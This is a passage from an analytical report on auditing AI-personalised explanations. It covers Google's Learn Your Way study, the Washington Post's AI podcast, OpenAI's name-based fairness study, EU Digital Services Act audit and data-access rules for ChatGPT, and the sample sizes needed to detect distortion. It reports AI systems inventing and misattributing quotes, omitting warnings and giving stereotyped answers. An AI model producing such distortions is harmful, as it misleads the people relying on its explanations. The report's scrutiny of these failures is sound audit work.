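An error in the rewritten text can therefore carry over into everything else. A student who compared the slides with the audio lesson would find that they agreed, and might take that as a sign that both were right.

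One of the paper's own examples contains a small mistake of this kind. To explain markets to a soccer fan, the tool uses the transfer market, in which clubs buy and sell players, and treats a player's income and his value to the clubs as the same thing. But the transfer fee goes to the selling club, while the player's income is his wage. The mistake is minor because clubs usually pay more to players they value more. Still, only students who chose soccer would read the example, so a classmate who chose music could not notice the mistake.

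Martín and colleagues evaluated the tool on ten texts from OpenStax, a provider of free textbooks, on subjects from history to physics. They used three grade levels (7th grade, 10th grade and undergraduate) and three interests (basketball, music and food), and randomly assigned each text three of the nine combinations. Three education experts then rated each part of the result on several criteria, scoring 1 for "agree", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for "disagree".

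The overall experience scored above 0.90 on every criterion, presumably including accuracy and coverage. In *Learn Your Way*, Google's announcement of the tool, Elidan and Haramaty (2025) give a lower figure, "0.85 or higher", perhaps because they averaged the ratings differently.

These averages could hide serious errors. Thirty versions with three raters each make 90 ratings per criterion. An accuracy score of 0.90 could come from 72 ones and 18 halves, meaning the raters found only minor inaccuracies or gaps, or from 81 ones and nine zeros. The instructions reserve a zero for major inaccuracies, claims that contradict the source or missing major concepts. If all three raters gave zeros to the same three versions, one version in ten would be seriously wrong.

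The criteria are good, though the accuracy criterion mixes faithfulness with truth because it covers whether the text is both "faithful to the source and accurate". As a separate criterion, the raters judged whether the text gave priority to the source's core concepts. This covers emphasis, which most claim-by-claim checks leave out.

The main weakness is that the experts saw few of the versions the tool can produce. Ten texts in nine combinations make 90 versions, and the experts rated 30 of them. The tool can also produce versions for settings that weren't tested, such as the paper's illustrations of a 6th-grade version for a gamer and examples for students interested in soccer and art. If the tool offered eight grade levels and ten interests, the same ten texts would have 800 versions, and the experts would have missed 96% of them. Gemini might also write a different text each time for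 the same student.

Even if all 30 versions had been flawless, up to one in ten of the rest could still have a serious fault. Comparing grade levels is harder still because, with about ten versions per level, a fault in 20% of the 7th-grade versions would show up in only two texts.

Google also ran a trial with 60 students aged 15 to 18. Half studied a chapter on adolescent brain development with Learn Your Way and half used an ordinary PDF reader. In a test a few days later, the Learn Your Way group scored 78% and the other group 67%. This kind of test is useful for auditing faithfulness because all the students answered the same questions about the chapter, so a version that left out a key point could lower its readers' scores.

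The published averages for Learn Your Way combine all the versions, so a mistake that affected three of the 30 students would barely lower the result. Learn Your Way also included quizzes, so tailoring may have contributed little to the better scores.

### A podcast that failed its own review

In December 2025 the Washington Post added Your Personal Podcast to its app. The podcast combines about four news stories, chosen based on what the user has read and listened to and which topics they follow (Digiday, *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*). Listeners can also choose the topics, a pair of AI hosts and a length of four to eight minutes. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) reports that one language model turns each article into a short script and a second checks the script for accuracy.

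Before the Washington Post launched its AI podcast, testers judged whether scripts were publishable, and between 68% and 84% failed across three rounds, as Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’: Why The Washington Post launched an error-ridden AI product*. The internal review concluded that further small prompt changes were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended releasing the podcast, with a label warning of errors, and promised to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

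*Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) lists several kinds of error that staff found within 48 hours of the launch. Some were mispronunciations. The more serious ones were invented quotes, quotes attributed to the wrong person and a source's opinion presented as the newspaper's position. This last error is hard for a listener to catch, because the quoted words may be accurate.

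The failure rates don't measure how many scripts contained a distortion. The Post told its testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and some scripts may have failed for their pronunciation or tone. If, for example, 30 of 100 scripts were clearly unpublishable, 40 were doubtful and 30 were fine, the failure rate would be 70% under the Post's rule but 30% if testers passed the doubtful scripts.

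Even the lower figure would be bad for listeners, because each episode contains about four stories. If each script covered one story and failed independently of the others, a 30% failure rate would put at least one failed script in 76% of episodes. A 68% failure rate would put at least one in about 99% of episodes.

The Post's rule suited its purpose, which was to find as many problems as possible. To estimate a distortion rate, a tester would also have to record why each script failed and how certain the verdict was. The published range doesn't include the number of scripts or show whether the results improved between rounds or whether the failures depended on the listener's choices. For example, a four-minute episode might omit more qualifications than an eight-minute one.

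A Post spokesperson defended the release, saying that a beta version before the full launch is a normal stage of product development. The Post also advised listeners, in a note in the app, to check the podcast against its sources. Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, told The Rebooting, a podcast about the media business, that engineers can live with getting something slightly wrong, while journalists often see it as the end of the world.

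Although releasing a beta version can reveal faults that testers have missed, these testers had already failed most of the scripts, and according to the review, further small changes were unlikely to help much. Someone who is driving also can't easily follow the advice to check the sources.

The union that represents the Post's journalists objected that the newspaper corrects errors in its articles but held the podcast to a lower standard. Errors are harder to correct in a personalised podcast because an invented quote may occur in only one person's episode. The newspaper can correct it only if it has kept the script and knows who heard it.

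Khosla also made a good case for tailoring the news. A 20-year-old may need hours of background on the war in Gaza, while an older reader already knows most of it. But the choice of background can slant the story. Testers who read one script at a time could miss a difference in slant between age groups, just as graders could miss the skew in Apple's summaries.

It is unclear whether the podcast still exists. In early 2026 the Post laid off more than a third of its employees, and its audio department was reportedly "all but eliminated", according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* claims that the cuts also ended the AI podcasts. But the May 2026 description of an interview with Khosla in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* says the Post is still experimenting with them. The Post does not appear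 to have published a later failure rate.

### Real requests under different names

OpenAI made much fuller use of its access to real conversations. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, which often suggests a gender or ethnicity. For a study published in October 2024, the company tested whether the name alone changes the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

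1. The researchers take a request that a real user once sent.
2. They replay it with different stored names, such as William and Jessica, and keep everything else the same.
3. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compares the answers and decides whether the difference reflects a harmful stereotype.
4. The researchers receive totals and descriptions of general patterns, but not the private conversations.

In one example, ChatGPT was asked for five simple projects for "ECE". It gave Jessica projects in early childhood education and William projects in electrical and computer engineering. Like Apple's model with ambiguous pronouns, ChatGPT had to guess the meaning, and its guess followed a stereotype.

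A single pair of answers proves very little, because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it read "ECE" as engineering 60% of the time regardless of the user's name, William's and Jessica's answers would still differ in 48% of pairs. Half of those differing pairs would follow the stereotype and half would reverse it.

Repeating the request many times makes it possible to remove this chance variation. If William gets engineering with probability p and Jessica with probability q, then

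stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs = p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

With p and q both at 60%, the result is zero. If they were 90% and 30%, it would be 60 points, which is the effect of the name. The calculation preserves the direction of each difference, so it doesn't hide a real gap, as subtracting overall disagreement can.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, which appeared at a 2025 machine-learning conference, covers six OpenAI models, 66 tasks, two genders and four ethnic groups, and draws on millions of interactions. The judge found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. They were most common when the task was writing a story. The overall quality of the answers did not differ between groups.

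To check the judge, OpenAI had people rate some of the same answers, using public conversations so that nobody had to read private ones. The judge's ratings matched the human ones more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on ethnic ones, so the results for gender are more reliable. People may discuss different things in private than in conversations they know will be public, so the judge could be less accurate on private chats.

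A judge that is right 90% of the time could easily misestimate a rate as low as 0.1%. If it wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 100, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about ten to one. Subtracting the reversed pairs cancels these false alarms if they are equally common in both directions, but it doesn't account for the stereotypes the judge missed.

OpenAI could estimate how many stereotypes the judge misses without reading anyone's messages. It could mix 200 invented pairs with known stereotypes into the private ones and count how many the judge finds. If the judge found 150, three-quarters of them, a measured rate of 0.1% would suggest a true rate of about 0.13%. The invented pairs would have to be about as subtle as the real ones. If they were more obvious, the test would overstate the share of real stereotypes the judge catches.

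OpenAI also acknowledged that the study mainly covered English text conversations, used names common in the United States and treated gender as binary. Another limit was that it tested only names, although ChatGPT can learn about users in other ways. Like the typed profiles in other audits, the replays therefore measure the effect of one detail very well but could miss much of what ChatGPT does differently for real women and men.

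Harmful stereotyping is also a much narrower category than distortion. The judge found occasional differences in tone, language complexity and level of detail, most of which do not count as harmful. But if women got a slightly simpler account of the stroke trial that left out the dizziness, that omission would matter more than many stereotypes. The same replays could detect it if the judge also had a list of facts that every answer should contain.

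A year later, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most questions to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones. The accompanying test used about 500 questions on 100 topics and varied how politically loaded the wording was. It was not designed to isolate the effect of a user's saved memories, which the Princeton researchers measured.

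### What companies can test and outsiders can't

The biggest advantage of a company audit is its size. If 0.1% of answers contained a harmful stereotype, the 576 voting-advice answers in the Princeton audit would probably have included at most one. The answers to a million replayed requests would include about 1,000, enough to compare tasks.

A large user base matters even more for studying small groups. If one user in 5,000 is on dialysis, a researcher who recruits 5,000 users at random can expect to find one, while a chatbot with 50 million users has about 10,000. But the company would have to identify these patients, probably by searching users' conversations for signs of kidney disease. Many would object to that even if the aim were to protect them. Asking for volunteers would be more respectful, though the patients with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree.

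A company can also rerun a request with the same model, hidden instructions, search results and memories, changing only one detail. The Princeton researchers could only switch memory on or off, but OpenAI could delete a single note, such as "fell twice last winter", and ask about the stroke drug another 20 times. Deleting that note should change the answer, but deleting "votes Republican" should not change what the answer says about dizziness.

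But replaying one request doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. Someone who gets a simpler first answer may ask simpler questions afterwards, so small differences could grow. The company would need simulated users or a live experiment to study this. Unless it was testing an improvement, a live experiment would deliberately give some people worse answers.

None of this makes a company an independent auditor of its own product. Google chose the texts, settings and scoring criteria for its test, and OpenAI decided which differences to count as harmful. Their choices may have been reasonable, but an outsider might have included soccer fans in Google's test or counted missing warnings as harmful in OpenAI's.

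Companies can also keep bad results to themselves. Of the three checks, the companies published the two with favourable results, and the unfavourable one came out through a leak. This pattern is consistent with selective publication, but three cases are too few to prove it. Peer review solves only part of the problem. The conference's reviewers could assess OpenAI's method, but they could hardly check its labels against private conversations or know about studies the company had decided not to submit.

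Requiring companies to publish everything could make their testing more lenient, though. The Post's testers may have been so strict because they expected only colleagues to see the results. If the newspaper had known it would have to publish the failure rate, it could have told them to pass doubtful scripts and reported a much better figure for the same podcast. Compulsory outside audits would reduce this temptation, as would requiring companies to publish their testing instructions and the number of doubtful cases.

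### Records that would make the results checkable

Most of what outsiders would need is fairly ordinary information that the companies probably had at some point.

| Check | Published result | Records needed to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn Your Way | Above 0.90 on every criterion | The 30 versions, the original texts, and every rating with its grade level and interest |
| Washington Post podcast | 68% to 84% of scripts failed | The scripts and articles, the listener settings, and each verdict with its reason and a mark for doubtful cases |
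| OpenAI's name study | Harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases | Counts of stereotyped and reversed pairs for each task, group and model, and the judge's error rates |

Google could release its records most easily, because OpenStax texts are free and the student profiles were invented. The Post would have to publish embarrassing scripts, but they were based on its own articles. OpenAI can't publish private conversations, but it did release the hidden instructions that tell the model a user's name, so outsiders can repeat the experiment with public or invented requests. If they got very different results for the same model and tasks, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.

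To make future checks possible, a company would need to store the following for each explanation in a sample:

- the source as it stood at the time, because a later correction to a trial report could make a faithful explanation look wrong
- the parts of the user's profile and memory that the system received
- the full prompt, including hidden instructions and any pages the system retrieved
- the model version and its settings
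- the finished explanation and any automatic verdict on it

Such a log would contain some of the most private information a company holds, so it should be as small as possible. Logging one in every 10,000 explanations would be enough for many purposes. At that rate, a chatbot that writes 100 million explanations a month would log 10,000 of them, and the company could delete these after a fixed period. The company would have to sample small groups of users more heavily, preferably with their consent.

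The company could still remove bad cases before anyone looked. To prevent this, it could number every explanation and publish a cryptographic hash of the full list each day. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered the list. An outside body would then pick numbers at random, and the company would have to produce the matching records. The company would have to keep all the records until the draw, which could be only hours later. This method wouldn't reveal explanations the company had never listed, so the outside body would also need to ask the chatbot some questions of its own and check that the answers were on the list.

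A sample is enough to estimate how often an error occurs, but not to correct every instance of it. The Post would need the script of every episode to tell everyone who heard an invented quote that it was false.

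## The EU's audit and data-access rules applied to ChatGPT

Google, the Washington Post and OpenAI each decided what to test and publish, but OpenAI will soon lose part of that choice in the European Union. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Google Search and Bing are the only other search engines with this status.

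Four articles of the Act matter most for tailored explanations:

- Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service every year.
- Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds.
- Article 37 requires it to hire an independent auditor every year.
- Article 40 requires it to give data to regulators and researchers.

OpenAI must also assess any new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks, and a new memory system could meet that test. OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. This would preserve some of the records an outsider needs, but it would preserve the explanations themselves only if OpenAI used them in its assessment.

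### When the duties begin

The extra duties under the Digital Services Act do not yet apply to ChatGPT in early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the companies four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is the end of December, which is the deadline PPC Land reports. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, a month too early.

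The first audit will take much longer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) starts the first audited period four months after notification and requires the auditor to finish the report within a year of that date. The first report on ChatGPT is therefore due around the end of 2027. It won't cover the answers ChatGPT gave in 2026, and OpenAI may have replaced its models several times by then.

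### What the auditor examines

OpenAI will choose and pay its own auditor, as Meta did with Guidehouse, but the auditor must meet legal tests of independence. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) note in *Doing Audits Right?* that firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte carry out these audits, and that using traditional auditors raises questions about conflicts of interest and expertise.

The auditor will have far better access than Guidehouse, which worked mostly from totals. OpenAI must provide all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and give the auditor access to its computer systems, testing environments and premises. The auditor could read real explanations of a drug trial alongside the saved memories that shaped them.

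The audit checks whether OpenAI meets its legal duties, and it covers the faithfulness of ChatGPT's answers only indirectly. The auditor examines whether OpenAI, in its risk assessment, identified and analysed its risks diligently and tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor also examines whether the countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing the situation before and after they were introduced.

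Suppose OpenAI discovers that ChatGPT often omits the dizziness when explaining the stroke trial to older people, and adds a hidden instruction to mention every common side effect. The auditor has to judge whether the instruction worked, most obviously by comparing omission rates before and after it was added. If OpenAI never looked for such omissions, the auditor has to decide whether a diligent company would have.

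The auditor must always test the company's internal controls, but it has to test algorithms such as the chatbot's only if it has reasonable doubts or considers the tests necessary. Otherwise, it can rely on analysing information, much of it from the company. The auditor's doubts can come from its own scepticism or from outside evidence. A small independent study like Princeton's could therefore persuade an auditor with full access to run a large one.

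For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal obligations negative. A reader could learn that OpenAI was rated "positive with comments" on risk reduction without learning how often ChatGPT omits a side effect.

### Choosing a sample under Article 12

Under Article 12 of the European Commission's audit rules, an auditor who relies on a sample must choose the sample size and sampling method without interference from the company and justify both in the report. The sample must be representative. The auditor must also consider several other factors "as appropriate", which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

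| Factor in Article 12 | Possible meaning for explanations of the stroke trial |
|---|---|
| The audited period | Draw explanations from every month of the year |
| Changes to the service | Draw separate samples before and after a new model or memory feature |
| Changes in context | Include explanations written after a new safety warning about the drug |
| Personalisation | Compare users with long histories, short histories and memory switched off |
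| Other relevant divisions | Separate the languages, and separate answers that used web search from those that did not |
| Minors, vulnerable groups and minorities | Include enough explanations for teenagers and for people with kidney disease |

Letting the auditor pick conversations at random isn't enough to avoid interference, because somebody first has to decide which conversations contain an explanation of a trial. If OpenAI's software finds them by searching for the drug's name, it will miss the child who asks "does Grandpa's pill work?", and the auditor will be sampling from a list with hardly any children on it. Sekwenz and colleagues describe a similar weakness in social media research, which often collects posts by hashtag and can miss parts of a topic. The auditor could check OpenAI's list by reading a few thousand conversations that the software left out.

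A representative sample can also contain too few explanations written for a small group of users. If one user in 200 has kidney disease, a sample of 10,000 explanations will include about 50 for users with the disease. If five of those 50 contain a distortion, the true rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The auditor would have to sample extra explanations for this group and reweight the results, as with the Dutch voter profiles.

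Article 12 also requires the auditor to choose the sample to minimise "detection risk", the risk of missing a relevant misstatement. The rules define a misstatement as an error, omission or misrepresentation in what the company has given the auditor. The sample size should therefore depend on what OpenAI declares. Suppose it declares that ChatGPT always mentions the dizziness, but ChatGPT omits it from 1% of explanations. A random sample of 100 explanations would contain no omissions 37% of the time, and the auditor would wrongly accept the claim. With 300 explanations, the risk falls to 5%.

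The required sample grows quickly when the auditor wants the same assurance for different kinds of users. Sampling 300 explanations for each of the EU's 24 official languages, both with memory on and with memory off, requires 14,400 explanations in total. Splitting users into three age groups would triple that. No auditor will check every combination, so the written justification is important for showing critics which groups the auditor left out.

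Sekwenz and colleagues examined how the first risk assessment and audit reports under the Act dealt with sampling, and what the variation in methods means for common audit standards. They conclude that no single method suits every platform, and propose drawing a separate sample for each risk and having people analyse the content against the relevant legal standards.

They also distinguish between content sampled before and after a platform's moderation. The nearest equivalents for ChatGPT are the model's draft and the answer that reaches the user after any filters. If 5% of drafts omitted the dizziness but only 1% of finished answers did, OpenAI could reasonably claim that its filter worked. Auditors of faithfulness need the finished answers most, because users don't read the drafts, but the drafts would show how much the faithfulness of those answers depends on the filter.

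### Setting a threshold under Article 10

Before starting work, the auditor has to design the methods and set a materiality threshold, the point beyond which the company's failings or misstatements would reasonably affect the verdict. Article 10 allows the threshold to be a number or a description. The audit report has to include the threshold and any later changes to the methods, so the auditor can't relax the standard after seeing the results without disclosing it.

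A useful threshold for tailored explanations would specify the type of error, the maximum rate and the group it applies to. If the auditor accepted distortions in up to 5% of all explanations, System A from the first section would pass with an overall rate of 3.8%, even though it misinformed 20% of the smaller group. It would fail if the auditor applied the 5% limit to each group separately.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. If 20 of 500 explanations contain a distortion, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could be about 6%. If 80 of 2,000 contain one, the measured rate is still 4%, but the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. The rules require a "reasonable level of assurance", which they define as high but not absolute, without giving a percentage.

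A more serious weakness is that the auditor bases the criteria on information from the company about its internal controls, including the company's own benchmarks. OpenAI's study of users' names counted harmful stereotypes, so a threshold built on that benchmark would not cover missing warnings. The auditor can criticise a benchmark and still reach a positive conclusion with comments. The Meta settlement left less to the auditor's judgement because it included a formula for variance and agreed numerical targets.

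Under the definition, failings can be material "individually or aggregated", so an auditor could argue that a small slant across a million explanations is material even if no single explanation contains a distortion. The uneven ethnic labels in Apple's summaries were a problem of this kind. OpenAI could reply that the definition concerns a company's failures to meet its duties, and that a slightly slanted answer breaches no duty. The auditor's argument would be stronger if OpenAI had known about the slant and left it out of its risk assessment.

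### Whether researchers can reach private chats

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can access through the service, and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, but only for "vetted" researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), both groups must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study systemic risks in the EU. Vetted researchers must also belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge.

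Article 40(12) almost certainly doesn't cover private chats. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, uses a library or API of public posts as the example in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). That is useful for studying X, but most of what ChatGPT writes has only one reader. Some users publish their conversations, but they probably choose funny or shocking ones, which would make a poor sample.

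Article 40(4) might cover them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request, including users' profile information, the content that individuals saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of experiments on new features. The list seems written for social media and shopping sites, but an explanation of the stroke trial is content that one individual saw, and a saved memory is arguably profile information. Researchers can't test this reading on ChatGPT until OpenAI's duty to provide data begins.

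Privacy law restricts such a request without ruling it out. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The researchers explain why they need the data and name a legal basis under the GDPR. Health information and political opinions need a further justification.
2. Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible because OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, has 80 working days to decide, or longer in justified cases. It can consult the data protection authorities.
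3. If it approves the application, it sends OpenAI a formal request with conditions. For example, researchers might have to analyse the chats in a secure computing environment without receiving a copy.
4. OpenAI can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities. Commercial interests are not an automatic reason to refuse.

If the request stands, OpenAI must provide the data, and that legal obligation is its basis under the GDPR for doing so. The researchers wouldn't necessarily need each user's consent, so the sample could include people who would never have joined the Princeton audit, though they might reasonably object to being included.

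A narrow request would be easier to justify. Researchers could ask for 2,000 explanations of a few named drugs, with each user's age group and memory setting but no names or other conversations. But they couldn't then tell whether the tailoring was appropriate. If an explanation opened with a drug's risk of dizziness, they wouldn't know that the user had fallen twice last winter. A compromise would be to run an AI judge on the full records inside the secure environment and release only the scores and totals.

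Article 40(1), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives regulators more direct access by letting Coimisiún na Meán or the Commission demand any data necessary to monitor compliance. The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots with invented voters, but a regulator with this power could ask for the advice real voters received.

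### AlgorithmWatch's request about Google

The closest precedent so far is an application for data on Google's AI Overviews, described in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, applied under Article 40(4) in late October 2025, the first week the new rules allowed it. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the overview, because news sites that lose their visitors may not survive. In its own tests that September, several overviews named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, although he had left office in May.

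In February 2024, when the access rules were originally due to start, AlgorithmWatch submitted a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections. The detailed rules arrived 20 months later, long after the elections.

The status of the Google request is unclear. AlgorithmWatch sent it to the German regulator, but the Irish one makes the final decision because Google's EU base is also in Ireland. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its access as a vetted researcher. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor the Irish regulator appears to have announced an approval, and no results seem to be public. Vermeulen and Lemoine may know of an unannounced decision, or they may have meant that AlgorithmWatch had applied for access.

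Other applications have moved slowly too. The German regulator had received eight by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, issued guidance in February 2026. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a later article by the Irish law firm Matheson, reports that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data for researchers and had reportedly rejected one application. Researchers who apply for ChatGPT data in the first week of January 2027 may wait until about the end of April for a decision, and OpenAI could then ask for changes.

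Even if AlgorithmWatch got all the data it requested, researchers would learn little from it about faithfulness. The request concerns clicks, and an overview that misreports a trial can get as many clicks as an accurate one. To audit the explanations, researchers would have to request the texts, the pages Google retrieved and whatever Google used to personalise the answer. That request would be more intrusive than one for click totals and probably harder to get approved.

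### Answers without a web search

ChatGPT can answer a question about the stroke drug by searching the web or from what the model learned in training. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's strictest duties cover answers given without a search. The legal definition of a search engine refers to searching, in principle, all websites. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a conference talk, points out that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services.

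Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the data rights agency AWO, interpret the 159.1 million as users of the search function, who are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. But they note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that Article 34 covers risks from "related systems". Ordinary chat could be a related system, since the same model writes search answers and ordinary chat answers in the same window.

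The dispute could change the result of an audit. Suppose ChatGPT searches the web for 80% of doctors' questions about the trial and 40% of patients' questions. It always mentions the dizziness when it searches, but omits it half the time when it doesn't. An auditor who looked only at answers with a search would find no omissions in either group, but the omission rate across all answers would be 10% for doctors and 30% for patients. The decision to search is part of the tailoring here, so even an auditor judging only how the search function serves each group needs the answers given without a search.

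### Whether an inaccurate answer is a systemic risk

Inaccuracy isn't on the Act's list of systemic risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency lists illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and well-being, among others. An auditor therefore has to connect a distortion to one of these risks. A wrong date for a medieval battle probably wouldn't qualify, but omitting a drug's side effect could affect public health, and unequal error rates could amount to discrimination. Voting advice that almost never names certain parties is clearly connected to elections.

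Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a risk assessment should examine how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources, because a model's design affects the quality and reliability of the information that millions of people receive. Their argument is persuasive for errors that recur in one direction but weaker for scattered mistakes, which every large source of information makes.

The Act also sets no number of affected users at which a problem becomes systemic. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million declared EU users asked about a drug each month, and 1% of the answers left out an important warning, about 1,600 people a month would miss it. If all 1,600 were over 70, the case for calling the problem systemic would be much stronger than if they were a random selection of users.

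The US Federal Trade Commission can instead address inaccuracy through its general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which it used in 2026 to investigate AI companies. It doesn't have to prove a systemic risk, but a deception case depends on what the company led its customers to believe. If OpenAI advertised that memory never changes the facts in an answer, evidence that memory removed the dizziness warning could support a case even if it affected only a few hundred people. Without such a misleading claim, the case would be harder to make. The ban also doesn't require a yearly audit, so a company could go for years without anyone checking whether its explanations leave out the same warning for the same people.

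## The audits compared, and a sampling design for systematic distortion

Article 12 of the EU's audit rules requires auditors to justify their samples but doesn't specify a method. The audits described so far use several methods, each of which misses some problems.

| Auditor and system | Unit sampled | Comparison | Standard of truth | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ondov and colleagues, simplified medical abstracts | Sentence | AI systems and human writers | Expert ratings against the abstract | Differences between readers; rare severe errors |
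| Xu and colleagues, Google's AI Overviews | Claim | Claim and cited pages | The cited pages | Omissions; users with a search history |
| AI Forensics, Apple's summaries | Summary of an invented text | Versions that differ in one trait of a person in the text | The invented text | The live feature and real messages |
| Hannák and colleagues, Google search | Page of results | Real users and new accounts | None | Whether the pages were accurate |
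| Ali and colleagues, Facebook ads | Ad | Ads with the same targeting and different content | None | Ads the researchers didn't buy |
| Guidehouse, Meta's housing ads | Ad | Eligible and actual audiences | Agreed limits on variance | Errors in Meta's totals |
| Morosini and colleagues, X | Post shown to a simulated user | Accounts with the same behaviour and a different age, gender or location | None | Established accounts of real people |
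| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, voting advice | Answer to an invented voter | Recommended party and matching party | Two Dutch voting aids | Traits that a chatbot infers |
| Princeton researchers, ChatGPT on the midterms | Answer in a real account | Memory on and memory off | None | Omitted facts; people who wouldn't take part |
| Google, Learn Your Way | Rewritten textbook chapter | New version and original | The original and expert judgement | Versions the experts didn't read |
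| Washington Post, AI podcast | Script | Script and editorial standards | Testers' view of what was publishable | Differences between listeners |
| OpenAI, users' names | Pair of answers to a real request | The same request under two names | An AI judge's view of harmful stereotypes | Missing facts; traits other than names |

Most of the auditors either checked texts against a source or compared users, but not both, and most of those who compared users had no source to check against. To detect systematic distortion in explanations of the stroke trial, an auditor has to check each explanation against the trial report and the list of facts its reader needs, then compare the results for different readers.

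### How many explanations to read

Suppose a chatbot explains the stroke trial to doctors and patients, and an auditor reads 30 explanations without finding a distortion. That is weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable. If it distorted 10% of its explanations, a random sample of 30 would still contain no distortions 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate that such a result leaves plausible:

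highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of independent texts without a distortion

This is 10% for 30 texts and 1% for 300. "Independent" means that knowing about one text doesn't help predict the next, which is roughly true if the auditor picks each text at random from a different user.

Comparing two groups takes many more texts. If the distortion rates are p₁ and p₂, then

answers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

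The 7.85 comes from two conventional statistical choices. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting one that does. If the chatbot distorts 5% of explanations for doctors and 8% for patients, the auditor needs about 1,056 answers per group. That number falls to about 430 if the rates are 5% and 10%, and rises to about 8,200 if they are 5% and 6%.

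The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how small a gap matters. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a paper on what models leave out when they remember things about a user, gives some idea of realistic sizes. The researchers put one line about the user into a model's memory, for example that the user had dyslexia or had left school at 15, and counted how often the answers lacked information critical to a decision. They had predicted an increase of at least ten percentage points for Gemini and DeepSeek. The largest increase was eight points, for Gemini when the user spoke English as a second language, and all but two were five points or less.

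The paper concludes that identity alone barely leads models to withhold information. But Gemini's eight-point increase had a margin of error of seven points, and a test that imprecise would usually miss a three-point gap. It is reasonable to look for a gap that small, because it would still mean 30,000 more distorted explanations for every million patients.

The other target quantities need samples of a similar size. Estimating an overall distortion rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 independent answers. Detecting a difference in slant of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the size of the shift in the Princeton audit, takes about 1,570 answers per group. The Princeton researchers could use only 160 people because they compared each person's answers with memory on and off.

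### Users, questions and repeated answers

Few researchers can recruit 1,056 doctors, so they might ask each participant for 20 answers instead. Those answers are less informative than answers from 20 different people, because whatever the chatbot has stored about a user affects all of them. The within-user correlation measures this overlap. At 0, another answer from the same user is as informative as one from a new user, and at 1 it adds nothing. The required number of answers grows by a factor called the design effect:

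design effect = 1 + (answers per user − 1) × within-user correlation

With 20 answers per user and a within-user correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The auditor needs about 2,060 answers per group, from 103 users.

| Answers per user | Users per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,056 | 1,056 |
| 5 | 254 | 1,270 |
| 20 | 103 | 2,060 |
| 50 | 73 | 3,650 |

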